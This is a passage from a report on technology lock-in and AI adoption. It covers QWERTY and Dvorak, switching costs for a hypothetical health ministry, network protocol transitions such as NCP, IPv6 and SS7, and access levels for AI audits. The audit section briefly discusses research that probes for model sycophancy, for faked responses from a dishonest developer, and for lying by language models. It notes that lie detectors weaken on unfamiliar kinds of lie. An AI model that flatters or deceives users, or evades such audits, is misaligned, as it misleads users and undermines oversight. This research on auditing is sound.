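Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. David gives three reasons why this made QWERTY the standard. First, a typist's training had to match the machine's layout. Second, each employer that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn made the machines more attractive to buy. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could easily change the keys on its machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars therefore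 began to offer QWERTY.

David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on Dvorak became so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He attributed the failure to switch partly to the risk that an employer who paid to retrain a typist would lose the typist to another firm. He cautioned that one case could not show how much of the economy works this way.

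Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the records of typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They object that the Navy's two groups of typists were not comparable and that the Navy measured their improvement differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but used averages of the first four and last four days for the QWERTY group, which makes the improvement look smaller. A typist who gained one word per minute every day for 20 days would show a gain of 19 words per minute by the Dvorak group's measure and 16 by the QWERTY group's.

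According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a popular account, Dvorak apparently helped oversee the Navy research. His supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Earl Strong, who ran a 1956 government trial that favoured QWERTY. Neither side accepts the other's main trial as neutral, so the evidence doesn't show that QWERTY is inferior or that the two layouts are equally good.

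Much of David's explanation holds despite this dispute. Typists were expensive to retrain and keys were cheap to change, which would have favoured QWERTY whether or not Dvorak was faster. His critics do weaken the inference that a design is worse because it won by an early accident. An adopter that suspects its AI system is inferior would have to test an alternative on its own work to find out.

### When lock-in is a mistake

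Reason magazine's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes two claims about path dependence. The modest claim, which is hard to dispute, is that the past influences the future. The dramatic claim is that the past can lock people into choices that no longer suit them, so markets cannot be trusted to correct the error.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide the subject into three degrees. They illustrate each with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats, although they reject the common belief that Beta was better:

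- **First degree:** An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If the formats had been equally good, chance might have favoured VHS and nobody would have lost by it.
- **Second degree:** The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Beta might have developed advantages that early buyers had no way to foresee.
- **Third degree:** A better and feasible option existed, people had the information to recognise it, and they still failed to reach it. Most buyers might have preferred Beta, for instance, without any of them knowing that the others did.

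Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree, the avoidable mistake, as a market failure, and they argue that such cases are very difficult to establish. They don't regard a joint move to a better design as feasible if organising it would cost more than the move would gain. This is reasonable, because the cost of bringing thousands of users together is real, but it also makes their position hard to test. A defender of almost any surviving design can claim that replacing it must have cost too much, or somebody would have done it.

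Many AI adopters will probably be in the second-degree position. A ministry that selected a model in 2024 could not have known which one would suit it best in 2026, but it could have expected better models to appear, because developers were releasing them every few months. Its choice of model may have been sensible, but a contract that made any later change expensive was an avoidable mistake.

### How switching costs affect prices

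Paul Klemperer, an economist who studied switching costs in the 1980s, described three kinds: transaction costs, such as closing one account and opening another; the costs of learning a new product; and contractual costs, such as losing a loyalty discount. These costs mean that two identical products are no longer equal substitutes once a customer has chosen one of them.

Sellers who anticipate this may compete for new customers with low prices, then charge more once those customers cannot easily leave. Customers lose overall only if the later increase outweighs the early savings. Free credits for new users of a hosted model may fit this pattern, although a developer might also offer them just to let people try the product.

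Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro found that switching costs can make it easier for new companies to enter a market. If a company with a large captive base has to charge all its customers the same price, it may prefer to keep that price high and let a rival win the newcomers. A rival's success with new customers is therefore weak evidence that existing ones are free to move.

### The ministry's switching cost

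Suppose the ministry pays 10 million a year for its present service, and a rival developer offers an equally good one for 20 per cent less, a saving of 2 million a year. The ministry expects to spend 150,000 on retesting each application, 500,000 on re-tuning each of its three models, and 200 on retraining each member of staff. It also allows 5 million for running both systems side by side until it trusts the new one. The second column of figures repeats the estimate for a ministry with 80 applications but otherwise the same.

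| Item | 40 applications | 80 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting applications at 150,000 each | 6.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Re-tuning three models at 500,000 each | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Retraining 12,000 staff at 200 each | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Running both systems | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |
| Total | 14.9 million | 20.9 million |
| Time to repay at 2 million a year | about 7.5 years | about 10.5 years |

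Seven and a half years is a long time in a field where new models appear every few months, and it is an underestimate, because money saved in the future is worth less than money spent now. If the ministry discounts future savings by 5 per cent a year, the switch takes about nine and a half years to pay for itself. The rival would have to charge about half the present price for the ministry to recover its costs within three years, without discounting.

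The present supplier can make the same calculation. If the ministry plans five years ahead, the 14.9 million cost of switching comes to about 3 million a year. The supplier could raise its annual price to almost 13 million before a rival charging 10 million became cheaper. The ministry may also see less point in paying to monitor a system it cannot afford to leave.

The figures for 80 applications assume that the annual bill stays at 10 million while the number of applications doubles. If the bill doubles as well, a 20 per cent discount saves 4 million a year and the switch pays for itself in about 5.2 years, sooner than with 40 applications. This is because retraining costs the same however many applications there are, so a larger annual saving recovers that cost faster. Even if the costs of re-tuning and parallel running also double, the total is 27.4 million and the payback time is just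 under seven years. A rising switching cost therefore does not by itself show that an adopter is becoming more dependent, and the ministry has to compare it with what switching would save.

The cost of switching also depends heavily on timing. Developers retire old versions of hosted models, and the ministry would have to retest its applications when that happens even if it stayed. If it switches when a full retest is due anyway, the 6 million for retesting is no longer an extra cost, so the extra cost of switching falls to 8.9 million and the payback time to about four and a half years.

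The estimate covers only a change of model supplier. If the rival's model runs on the same cloud, the ministry can leave its storage, user accounts and security settings where they are. Moving those to another provider would be a separate project with its own costs. The estimate also assumes that the rival's service is as good as the current one, and that the ministry still has people who can judge that.

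### Losing the skill to judge a replacement

Arthur's adopters know what each design is worth to them. People who delegate work to AI may gradually lose that knowledge. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's equation to cover this possibility. The benefit of adopting path A, such as heavy delegation to AI, becomes:

benefit = (quality of the results ÷ effort) + (coordination gain × number of adopters)

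In Arthur's model, a design's natural value is fixed, whereas in Hila's version the quality of the results depends on how many people delegate. As more people accept AI output with little checking, undetected errors spread and people become worse at evaluating the output. In the formula, quality falls with every additional adopter, although Hila writes that it may rise at first and decline only beyond some threshold.

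Adoption can continue while quality falls. Suppose, for illustration, that with few adopters the quality of the results is 90 and the effort is 10, so the first part of the formula, quality divided by effort, gives 9. With 1,000 adopters, quality has dropped to 60 and the first part gives 6. But if each adopter adds 0.01 to everyone's coordination gain, the second part has grown to 10. The total is now 16, so delegating is more attractive to each person than before, even though quality has fallen by a third.

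Hila compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Here the selfish choice is to skip checking. A clerk who verifies every summary handles fewer cases than colleagues who don't, and may come under pressure to stop checking.

Hila does not think this outcome is inevitable. Some people care more about accuracy or understanding than speed, and if enough of them keep checking, the population can settle into a mixture of habits. Institutions can also change the incentives by requiring audits, records of where information came from, or disclosure of AI use.

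The argument is theoretical, and Hila offers no measurements of how quickly skill declines or where the threshold lies. The argument also concerns dependence on delegating work to AI, not on one supplier. A ministry whose clerks have forgotten how to sort referral letters would struggle to return to sorting by hand, but a rival's model could take over the task just as well as the present one.

Loss of skill can still make it harder for the ministry to leave its supplier, because it makes retesting more expensive. The estimate of 150,000 per application depends on staff being able to recognise a wrong answer. If they no longer can, the ministry has to hire outside specialists or rebuild the expertise first. If that doubled the cost of retesting to 300,000 per application, the total would reach 20.9 million, the same as in the table's 80-application column. Old test cases with known answers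 would help, but somebody has to notice when a change in medical practice makes those answers wrong.

### Evidence of switching between AI models

Much of the public evidence about switching comes from open-weight models, because their downloads and derivatives are visible on sites such as Hugging Face, whereas customers' requests to hosted models are private. The clearest sign that switching can be easy is Lambert and Brand's count of new derivatives, in which Llama's share fell by three-quarters from its peak while Qwen's rose to 69 per cent.

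This would not happen in Arthur's model once a lead had passed the threshold. Perhaps Llama's lead never did, or perhaps builders gain little from choosing the same parent as everyone else. Designs also change, which the basic model ignores. In the first worked example, design A needed a lead of more than 20. If a new version of B raises its natural value from 10 to 15, A needs a lead of more than 70, so newcomers can start choosing B again even after the market has tipped to A. Frequent releases probably make it harder for any model family to lock in newcomers permanently.

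But the count covers only new derivatives. Suppose adopters already run 1,000 derivatives of one family, and builders then create 200 new ones, 138 of them from a rival family. The rival has 69 per cent of new derivatives even though adopters have not replaced any of the original 1,000. In addition, many derivatives on Hugging Face are experiments that never become part of a working service, so their makers risked little by trying another parent model.

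Customers of an open-weight model can also switch hosts and keep the model, but the number of hosts doesn't show how many customers have switched.

The common request format for hosted models often makes the connection simple to change. A programmer may be able to redirect a basic application by changing the address, access key and model name. The 28 ministry applications that use an unmodified hosted model come closest to this case, but even they would need adjusted prompts and retesting. Retesting is the largest item in the ministry's estimate.

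The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a poor guide to how hard it would be to switch permanently. Access to the more widely used model soon returned, so some organisations could wait instead of switching.

None of this evidence covers an established public service with fine-tuned models and thousands of trained staff, where errors have serious consequences. To measure the cost of switching there, researchers would have to follow the same applications through a change of supplier and record what their owners spent. The ministry could produce one such figure by moving a single application to a rival model and comparing the bill for retesting with the 150,000 it had assumed.

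## How earlier network standards became fixed worldwide

The ministry can move one application to a rival model without asking any other organisation. A communications network operator has less freedom, because a machine that adopts a new protocol can use it to exchange data only with machines that also support it. The ARPANET's users gave up their original protocol within months of a deadline. IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, is still in general use three decades after engineers published its replacement. Telephone companies still use Signalling System No. 7, although its main weakness has been publicly known for years.

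### The ARPANET's change of protocol in 1983

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. Its computers communicated through a protocol called NCP. In July 1980 the network had more than 66 switching points and an estimated four to five thousand users, according to Haughney (1980), in *ARPANET Newsletter*. The government had invested over $50 million in it. Haughney, an officer at the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, told users that they would have to replace NCP over the next three years.

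NCP was inadequate for the radio and satellite networks that defence researchers were also building. Two protocols, TCP and IP, replaced it. IP carries small packets of data from one network to another, while TCP puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing.

Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, set 1 January 1983 as the deadline and told each organisation to start converting its own hosts by January 1982. A host with only NCP could not communicate with one that had only TCP/IP, so the plan relied on most hosts running both for a time, with a few relay hosts connecting the rest. To copy a file between incompatible hosts, for example, a user would log in to a relay, copy the file there with one protocol and send it on with the other.

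Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. With 90 of one and 40 of the other, the load is 3,600. If the original 200 hosts had split evenly into two incompatible groups, the load would have been 10,000. Postel called these numbers speculative, but they show how much easier a change becomes when most machines can use both protocols.

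In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Cerf (2009), who helped design TCP/IP, recalls that for almost five years before the deadline he promoted versions of it for as many operating systems as possible. He began pressing for a compulsory change only once these versions existed, in late 1981 or early 1982. The network's operators also rehearsed the change. A BTW Media history that draws on the network's newsletters describes a four-hour test on 1 October 1982 in which the switching computers rejected NCP traffic. The newsletters announced day-long tests for November and December, but Cerf remembers only two shut-offs that year.

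Malis (2022), the engineer who ran the changeover, explained in a message to a history mailing list, *pretty good video on internet history*, that the switching computers had a setting for each host that allowed or blocked NCP. On 1 January he blocked it for most hosts, but some already had permission to continue, and managers approved more exceptions as phone calls came in. According to BTW Media, the list of exceptions that the network published on 13 January had 44 addresses, and the last exception expired on 1 May. Administrators who wanted an exception had to justify it and supply a schedule for converting.

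The deadline had a visible effect. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, report how many listed hosts accepted a remote login over TCP:

- 28 December 1982: 95 of 314 (30 per cent)
- 4 January 1983: 151 of 315 (48 per cent)
- 22 February 1983: 190 of 325 (58 per cent)

The surveyors did not expect the figure to exceed 89 per cent, since some hosts did not offer such services. The survey measured compliance imperfectly because it counted machines that were switched off as failures and included computers outside the ARPANET. In *Question*, another message to the mailing list, McKenzie (2020) says the conversion ended in June 1983. The deadline is often called a "flag day", a date on which everyone changes at once, but it followed a year of preparation, and exceptions continued for several months afterwards.

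### IPv4 and IPv6

The ARPANET adopted IPv4, a version of IP whose addresses have 32 binary digits. This allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which was ample for a few hundred hosts but is too few for today's phones and laptops. In 1995 engineers published IPv6, whose addresses have 128 binary digits, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion of them.

IPv6's longer addresses needed a new packet layout, so IPv6 does not interoperate with IPv4. An IPv4 packet has no room for an IPv6 address, so a machine that supports only IPv4 cannot reply to one that supports only IPv6. Networks have to run both versions or put a translator between them.

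The engineers originally planned for everyone to run IPv4 and IPv6 together until all machines had IPv6, and then to retire IPv4. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), a document from the committee that oversees the internet's technical architecture, explains why this went so slowly. Internet providers and websites had little to gain from adding IPv6, because everyone they wanted to reach already had IPv4. An online shop that added IPv6 would win no new customers and would still have to maintain IPv4 for customers who had not switched. It could save money by turning IPv4 off only after almost everyone else had adopted IPv6.

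Address sharing also relieved the pressure. In a home network, the router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own public one, attaches a number called a port, and records which device the port belongs to. The reply comes back to that port, and the router passes it to the laptop. Internet providers can share addresses between homes in a similar way. One public address has 65,536 ports, so a provider that reserves 1,000 for each home can serve 65 homes from a single address.

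Address sharing makes it hard for an outside machine to start a connection to a device behind a router, so the makers of games and calling programs had to invent workarounds. Thaler's committee had warned that general use of address sharing would increase dependence on it, and had asked for plans to phase it out. But sharing and its workarounds solved immediate problems for the people who installed them, while IPv6 did not. Each improvement made IPv6 less urgent.

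Governments tried to speed up the move to IPv6. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Thaler judges that few of these measures were valuable enough to have much effect. Use of IPv6 grew significantly only some years after regional registries had run out of new IPv4 addresses. Organisations that were still growing quickly had the most reason to adopt it.

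Coordination between competitors seems to have helped more. If a website turned on IPv6 alone, visitors whose equipment handled it badly might switch to a rival. So on World IPv6 Day in 2011, competing companies turned it on together for a one-day trial. Some found no problems and left it on. A year later, large companies agreed to enable it permanently.

*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 reached 50.10 per cent on 28 March 2026, passing half for the first time. The share was 73 per cent in France and 72 per cent in India, but 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt. An average of several sources, including Google, gives 43 per cent worldwide.

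These figures don't show how much of all internet traffic uses IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) specifies that Google measures its own users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube. Bush points to a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass traffic to one another and IPv6 accounts for only about 10 per cent of it. Bush admits to checking just one exchange, and much video traffic probably bypasses such exchanges. Most people who use IPv6 also still need IPv4 to reach the rest of the internet. Thaler likewise distinguishes adopting a second technology from completing the move away from the first.

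Whether this slow change was a mistake is debatable. Address sharing brought billions of devices online at low cost, so each network may have been sensible to wait. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only when people could feasibly have reached something better, so they might say that the internet has not failed. But waiting is harder on newcomers and growing companies, which have to buy or share addresses, than on organisations that received plenty early on.

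### Signalling System No. 7

Telephone networks exchange control messages as well as speech. Before a phone can ring in another country, for example, the caller's network has to find out which network the phone is using. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) is the set of protocols for these messages in older networks, including 2G and 3G mobile networks.

The international SS7 standard dates from 1980, when most countries had a single telephone company, often owned by the state. These companies knew and trusted one another, so SS7 had no built-in way for a network to check who had sent a message or whether the sender was entitled to make the request. Later, countries opened their markets to competition and mobile customers expected their phones to work abroad, so operators worldwide had to exchange messages. Hundreds of operators now do so for billions of phones, and some have rented out their access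 to other companies.

In 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel publicly demonstrated that someone with access to the signalling network could find a phone's rough location. By the end of 2014 he and another researcher, Karsten Nohl, had shown that calls and text messages were also at risk. Ten years later, EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, was still telling the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, about significant weaknesses known for more than a decade. The standard is public and independent researchers were able to examine it, so secrecy does not explain the delay in fixing them.

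*FCC committee warns of diameter signaling network vulnerabilities* (Kinney, 2018) reported that Diameter, the protocol that does much of the same work in 4G networks, has similar vulnerabilities. 5G standards better protect messages between operators, but a 5G operator must still accept older kinds of message from networks that have not upgraded.

Operators can install filters that block suspicious messages. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, publishes guidance on filtering, and in 2023 it issued a code of conduct for operators that rent out access. But filters protect customers only if their own operator installs and maintains them, and the GSMA cannot force operators to do so.

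The British regulator Ofcom has concentrated on rented access. Its *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2024) explains that operators create addresses called Global Titles from some of their phone numbers and use them to send and receive signalling messages. Someone who misuses a Global Title can use it to help track people on other networks. An operator that leases one out therefore earns a fee for access that may harm other companies' customers.

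In April 2025 Ofcom banned British operators from leasing Global Titles to third parties. ISPreview reported Ofcom's conclusion that earlier efforts to control misuse "have not been effective". The ban applied to new leases immediately and to most existing ones from 22 April 2026. Comms Council UK (2025), a trade association, notes that two existing uses could continue until 22 October 2026 because they were complex to replace and there was no evidence of misuse. Ofcom expected little disruption, since legitimate businesses had other ways to provide their services.

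The ban makes misuse harder but does not add authentication to SS7. It covers only leases of British Global Titles, so a company may still be able to lease one elsewhere. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged other countries to follow, according to Mobile Europe.

American regulators have been slower to impose rules. *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed* (Schneier, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the FCC asked carriers what they were doing to prevent misuse of SS7 and Diameter for tracking, and which incidents since 2018 they knew of. Senator Ron Wyden wanted more, and according to Commsrisk he asked President Biden to set minimum security requirements for all American mobile providers and to make companies that lease Global Titles register. In a later statement about network security in general, the FCC favoured targeted rules over what it called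 inflexible and ambiguous requirements.

### What separates the three cases

| | ARPANET's NCP | IPv4 | SS7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | About 325 listed hosts in early 1983 | Millions of computers in 1995, billions of devices now | Hundreds of operators and billions of phones |
| Who could order a change | The Defense Communications Agency | Nobody for the whole internet | National regulators, each in its own country |
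| Compatibility with the replacement | Only through relays or hosts with both protocols | Only through translators or machines with both versions | Operators need both old and new signalling |
| Who bears the cost of the flaw | The network's sponsor and its users | Mostly newcomers and growing networks | People whose phones outsiders track or intercept |
| Result | Replaced within about six months of the deadline | Still in use alongside IPv6 | Still in use, with some new limits on access |

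The most obvious difference between the ARPANET in 1983 and the modern internet is size. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* argues that a deadline for switching to TCP/IP worked in 1983 because only about 400 hosts had to change (surveys from the time give a lower number), and that the modern internet is too big for one. But the ARPANET was also under a single authority, so the 1983 switch cannot show whether size or central control mattered more.

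On 12 June 2009 the United States ended analogue broadcasts by its full-power television stations, although millions of households still had analogue sets. The FCC licensed every station, and the government helped households pay for converter boxes. A deadline can evidently work on a very large installed base if one authority controls the whole network and someone helps pay for the equipment people need to keep their service. No regulator has such control over SS7, because an operator in one country has to accept messages from operators in nearly all the others.

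A standard can also change without any authority directing it if old and new versions work together. When a browser connects to a website, the connection can use the newest version of HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, that both support. A site that added HTTP/2 could therefore serve pages faster to people with recent browsers right away, even if no other site had changed, and continue to serve everyone else as before. Thaler notes that HTTP/2's designers did not aim to retire the older version.

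Some flaws last partly because the people they harm can't fix them. The Defense Department wanted to connect its networks, suffered from NCP's limits, and had the power to replace NCP. With SS7, the people at risk can't change the protocol, and an operator that spends money on better protection may be protecting itself from messages that another operator allows. Similarly, in Arthur's model of competing designs, each adopter considers only its own gain, even though its choice changes what the designs are worth to later adopters.

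### Where AI resembles a network standard

Network standards are a poor comparison for AI models. Two ministries can exchange documents even if one uses a model from OpenAI and the other uses Qwen, so either can switch models without waiting for the other. Developers also release new models every few months, and an adopter can often put a new one behind the same interface. Retesting takes work, but the adopter can do most of it without persuading others to switch.

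Retiring a hosted model resembles the ARPANET deadline. The developer sets a date after which requests to the old version fail. An adopter needs time to prepare, as the hosts did, and would benefit from a rehearsal and a way to request an extension. But the developer is a supplier with its own commercial interests, so the adopter can rely only on the notice and extensions that its contract provides.

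Request formats are closer to network protocols, but they are comparatively easy to translate. Thaler writes that a translator can often handle differences in syntax smoothly, but almost never differences in meaning. A small program can convert a request from one developer's format to another's because the main parts are the same: instructions, a user's message and a list of available tools. However, the program can't make the second developer's model interpret the instructions as the first developer's model would.

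The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest match to these earlier standards. Both ends of a connection have to support it, and each new tool that does makes it more useful to the owners of AI applications. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers in December 2025, far more than the number of hosts on the ARPANET. MCP at first had no standard way to check callers, which somewhat resembles SS7's reliance on trust. MCP's maintainers added one within months, while the installed base was still new.

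MCP has advantages that SS7 lacked. It is software that needs no special equipment, and its client and server agree on a version when they connect. But the ability to change versions could become unreliable if nobody uses it. Thaler recounts that many programs ignored or misread HTTP's version number, and their makers didn't notice because the number rarely changed. MCP products may develop the same fault if their makers test them with only one version.

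The ministry would also find it easier to change protocols inside its own organisation than outside it. Its 40 applications and ten record systems make 400 possible connections. If MCP's maintainers released an incompatible version, and the ministry moved half the applications and half the record systems to it, 200 connections would fail, because the 20 old applications could not connect to the five new servers, nor the 20 new applications to the five old servers. If it first made all ten servers support both versions, it could move the applications one at a time without breaking any connection. The ministry could order this because it runs both the applications and the servers. It could not order a hospital or foreign laboratory that connects to its servers to switch, so it might need to support the old version for them for years.

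Data formats can last longer than models or the tools that connect them. Many hospitals still exchange records in a version of the HL7 message format from the late 1980s, although a modern successor exists. Converters let new AI models read the old format, so hospitals have less reason to replace it. Address sharing similarly gave networks less reason to move from IPv4 to IPv6.

Chips and data centres also last for years, and the buildings and power connections can last for decades. But a ministry that switches from Nvidia's chips to AMD's can still communicate with ministries that stay with Nvidia, so the main obstacles to switching are its own code, contracts and investment. The comparison with networks applies only indirectly, because a popular toolkit attracts engineers and software. It fits fine-tuned derivatives and staff habits even less well. David's account of typists and their keyboards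 is a better guide to the difficulty of changing those.

A national package combines all these layers, so the buyer may be able to replace some parts in a month but be unable to change others alone. The government that buys it has some of the Defense Communications Agency's power, because it can set a date for its own ministries to convert and pay for the work. Its power ends where the package connects to systems in other countries, as Ofcom's does with Global Titles.

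## Getting the access, the right and the staff to examine a system

Before a government decides whether to keep or replace an AI system, it needs to know how well the system works. This requires access to the system, permission to test it and publish the results, and staff who know what to look for. Access and examiners are of little use without each other, so a ministry that funds examiners also needs the developer to grant them access.

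### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains how an examiner's access limits what an audit can conclude. It takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system. The table applies these levels to the invented health ministry, which uses a developer's hosted service for 36 applications and runs an open-weight derivative on its own machines for four.

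| Access | What the examiner can use | What it helps to establish | Where the ministry has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Its own test inputs and the system's outputs | How the system behaves on the cases tested | All 40 applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | How close the model came to a different answer | Four applications, and others if the developer supplies the probabilities |
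| White-box | Parameters, internal calculations and the freedom to fine-tune | Whether the model has knowledge or abilities that its normal answers do not reveal | Four applications |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs and the developer's own test results | Why a fault exists and how the developer dealt with it | Only its own fine-tuning data, tests and logs |

With black-box access, the ministry can submit a referral letter twice, changing only the patient's sex, and compare the answers. If they differ, it has found a fault. Matching answers do not rule out faults that other letters would reveal, and nobody can test every possible letter.

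White-box access can give better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box examiner can only collect conversations in which the model does not do this, but a white-box examiner can train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, so it is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them.

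White-box access also makes faults easier to find. An examiner can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, while an examiner with only black-box access has to use trial and error. An examiner with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove.

An audit of a Latin American child-welfare system shows the value of outside-the-box access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, report that the system used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. Their organisation, Eticas, had broad access to the data and learned that the system predicted entry into a protection programme that separated children from their families, rather than harm itself. The system used this measure because the model could predict it best, but many children suffer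 serious harm without entering such a programme. The auditors also found that the training data left out 16- and 17-year-olds, although the system scored them every month. An examiner with only the scores would have been unlikely to discover either fact.

There is also a case for simpler audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, and notes that it works with any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and call the AI black box largely a myth, because in their experience auditors mostly need to know what happened to the people a system scored.

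Their audit of Robot Laura, which predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, supports them. The auditors used interviews and 2,874 hospital records that gave the system's prediction and the patient's outcome. Among patients aged 18 to 39, high-risk predictions were correct for 67.9 per cent of men but only 39.3 per cent of women. The auditors could find this without the model's parameters, but they needed the outcomes, which the developer supplied and many adopters never collect.

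### How much access is worth asking for

An adopter needs bargaining power and time to get more access, so it helps to know when more access is worth seeking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small programs, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, how much of the model it could access and how many queries it could make, then measured its performance on three tasks.

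The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which a black-box examiner can already see.

The ministry's fairness checks are of this kind. Suppose its triage application wrongly marks 10 per cent of men's urgent letters and 14 per cent of women's as routine. By the usual statistical standards, the ministry would need about 1,000 urgent letters from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Seeing the model's parameters would probably not reduce that work much.

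In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's genuine response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. The average score rose by 0.08 when probes were also given the number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the model's last internal layer, and by 0.05 more with the layer closest to the input. It is harder for a developer to fake all the calculations that lead to an answer than to fake the answer alone.

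The third task was to recognise lies by four open-weight language models. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers scored 0.90, while probes with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer scored 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, and for one kind of lie, extra access made the results worse.

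The first two experiments used tiny models with five inputs, so their exact figures are a poor guide to a large hosted model, but the pattern is still useful in negotiations. If a developer refuses to let an adopter see inside the model, the adopter could ask for thousands of free test queries instead. That would be a reasonable trade for a fairness check, but a bad one if the adopter doubts that the developer's answers are genuine.

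### Time, information and protection against leaks

Examiners also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and a British government institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, correct mistakes and repeat surprising results.

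Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with much greater capabilities than the last
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or when the decision to release depends on the result

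The researchers designed the access levels partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. The levels are the researchers' interpretation, and the EU has not made them a legal standard.

Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards. The developer can run examiners' tests through an interface that never releases the parameters, or host examiners in a secure room on its own premises. It can also require them by contract to keep what they learn confidential, as financial auditors' clients do. Nuclear inspections are a precedent for such visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more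 than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

These safeguards take up the developer's staff time. A developer with thousands of customers cannot host a team from each, so adopters that want white-box examinations will probably have to share examiners or rely on a public authority.

### The European Union's powers

The strongest public powers of this kind are in Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to use them since August 2026 against companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based.

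Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

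An adopter cannot use these powers itself, but a company in the EU that builds a product on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission's AI Office about a suspected breach. It is also entitled to documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, except for some open-weight models. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so a complainant may never see the evidence behind a decision.

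A health ministry outside the EU has none of these rights. It may still benefit, because developers often offer the same model worldwide and a repair made for Europe could reach everyone. But a developer could make the change only in its European service.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some governments have given up part of their freedom to demand access. Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not require access to a foreign company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the company's software. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Vietnam and Britain, has a similar rule for source code. Malaysia made a similar promise to the United States in a trade agreement signed in October 2025.

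Supporters value these clauses because a government could otherwise demand a company's code and pass it to a local competitor. Critics fear that the clauses rule out routine inspections before a product goes on sale.

The USMCA's exceptions let a regulator or court obtain source code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. Mexico could therefore demand an American company's code after a diagnostic program harmed patients, but would probably breach the agreement by requiring every such company to deposit its code before selling anything.

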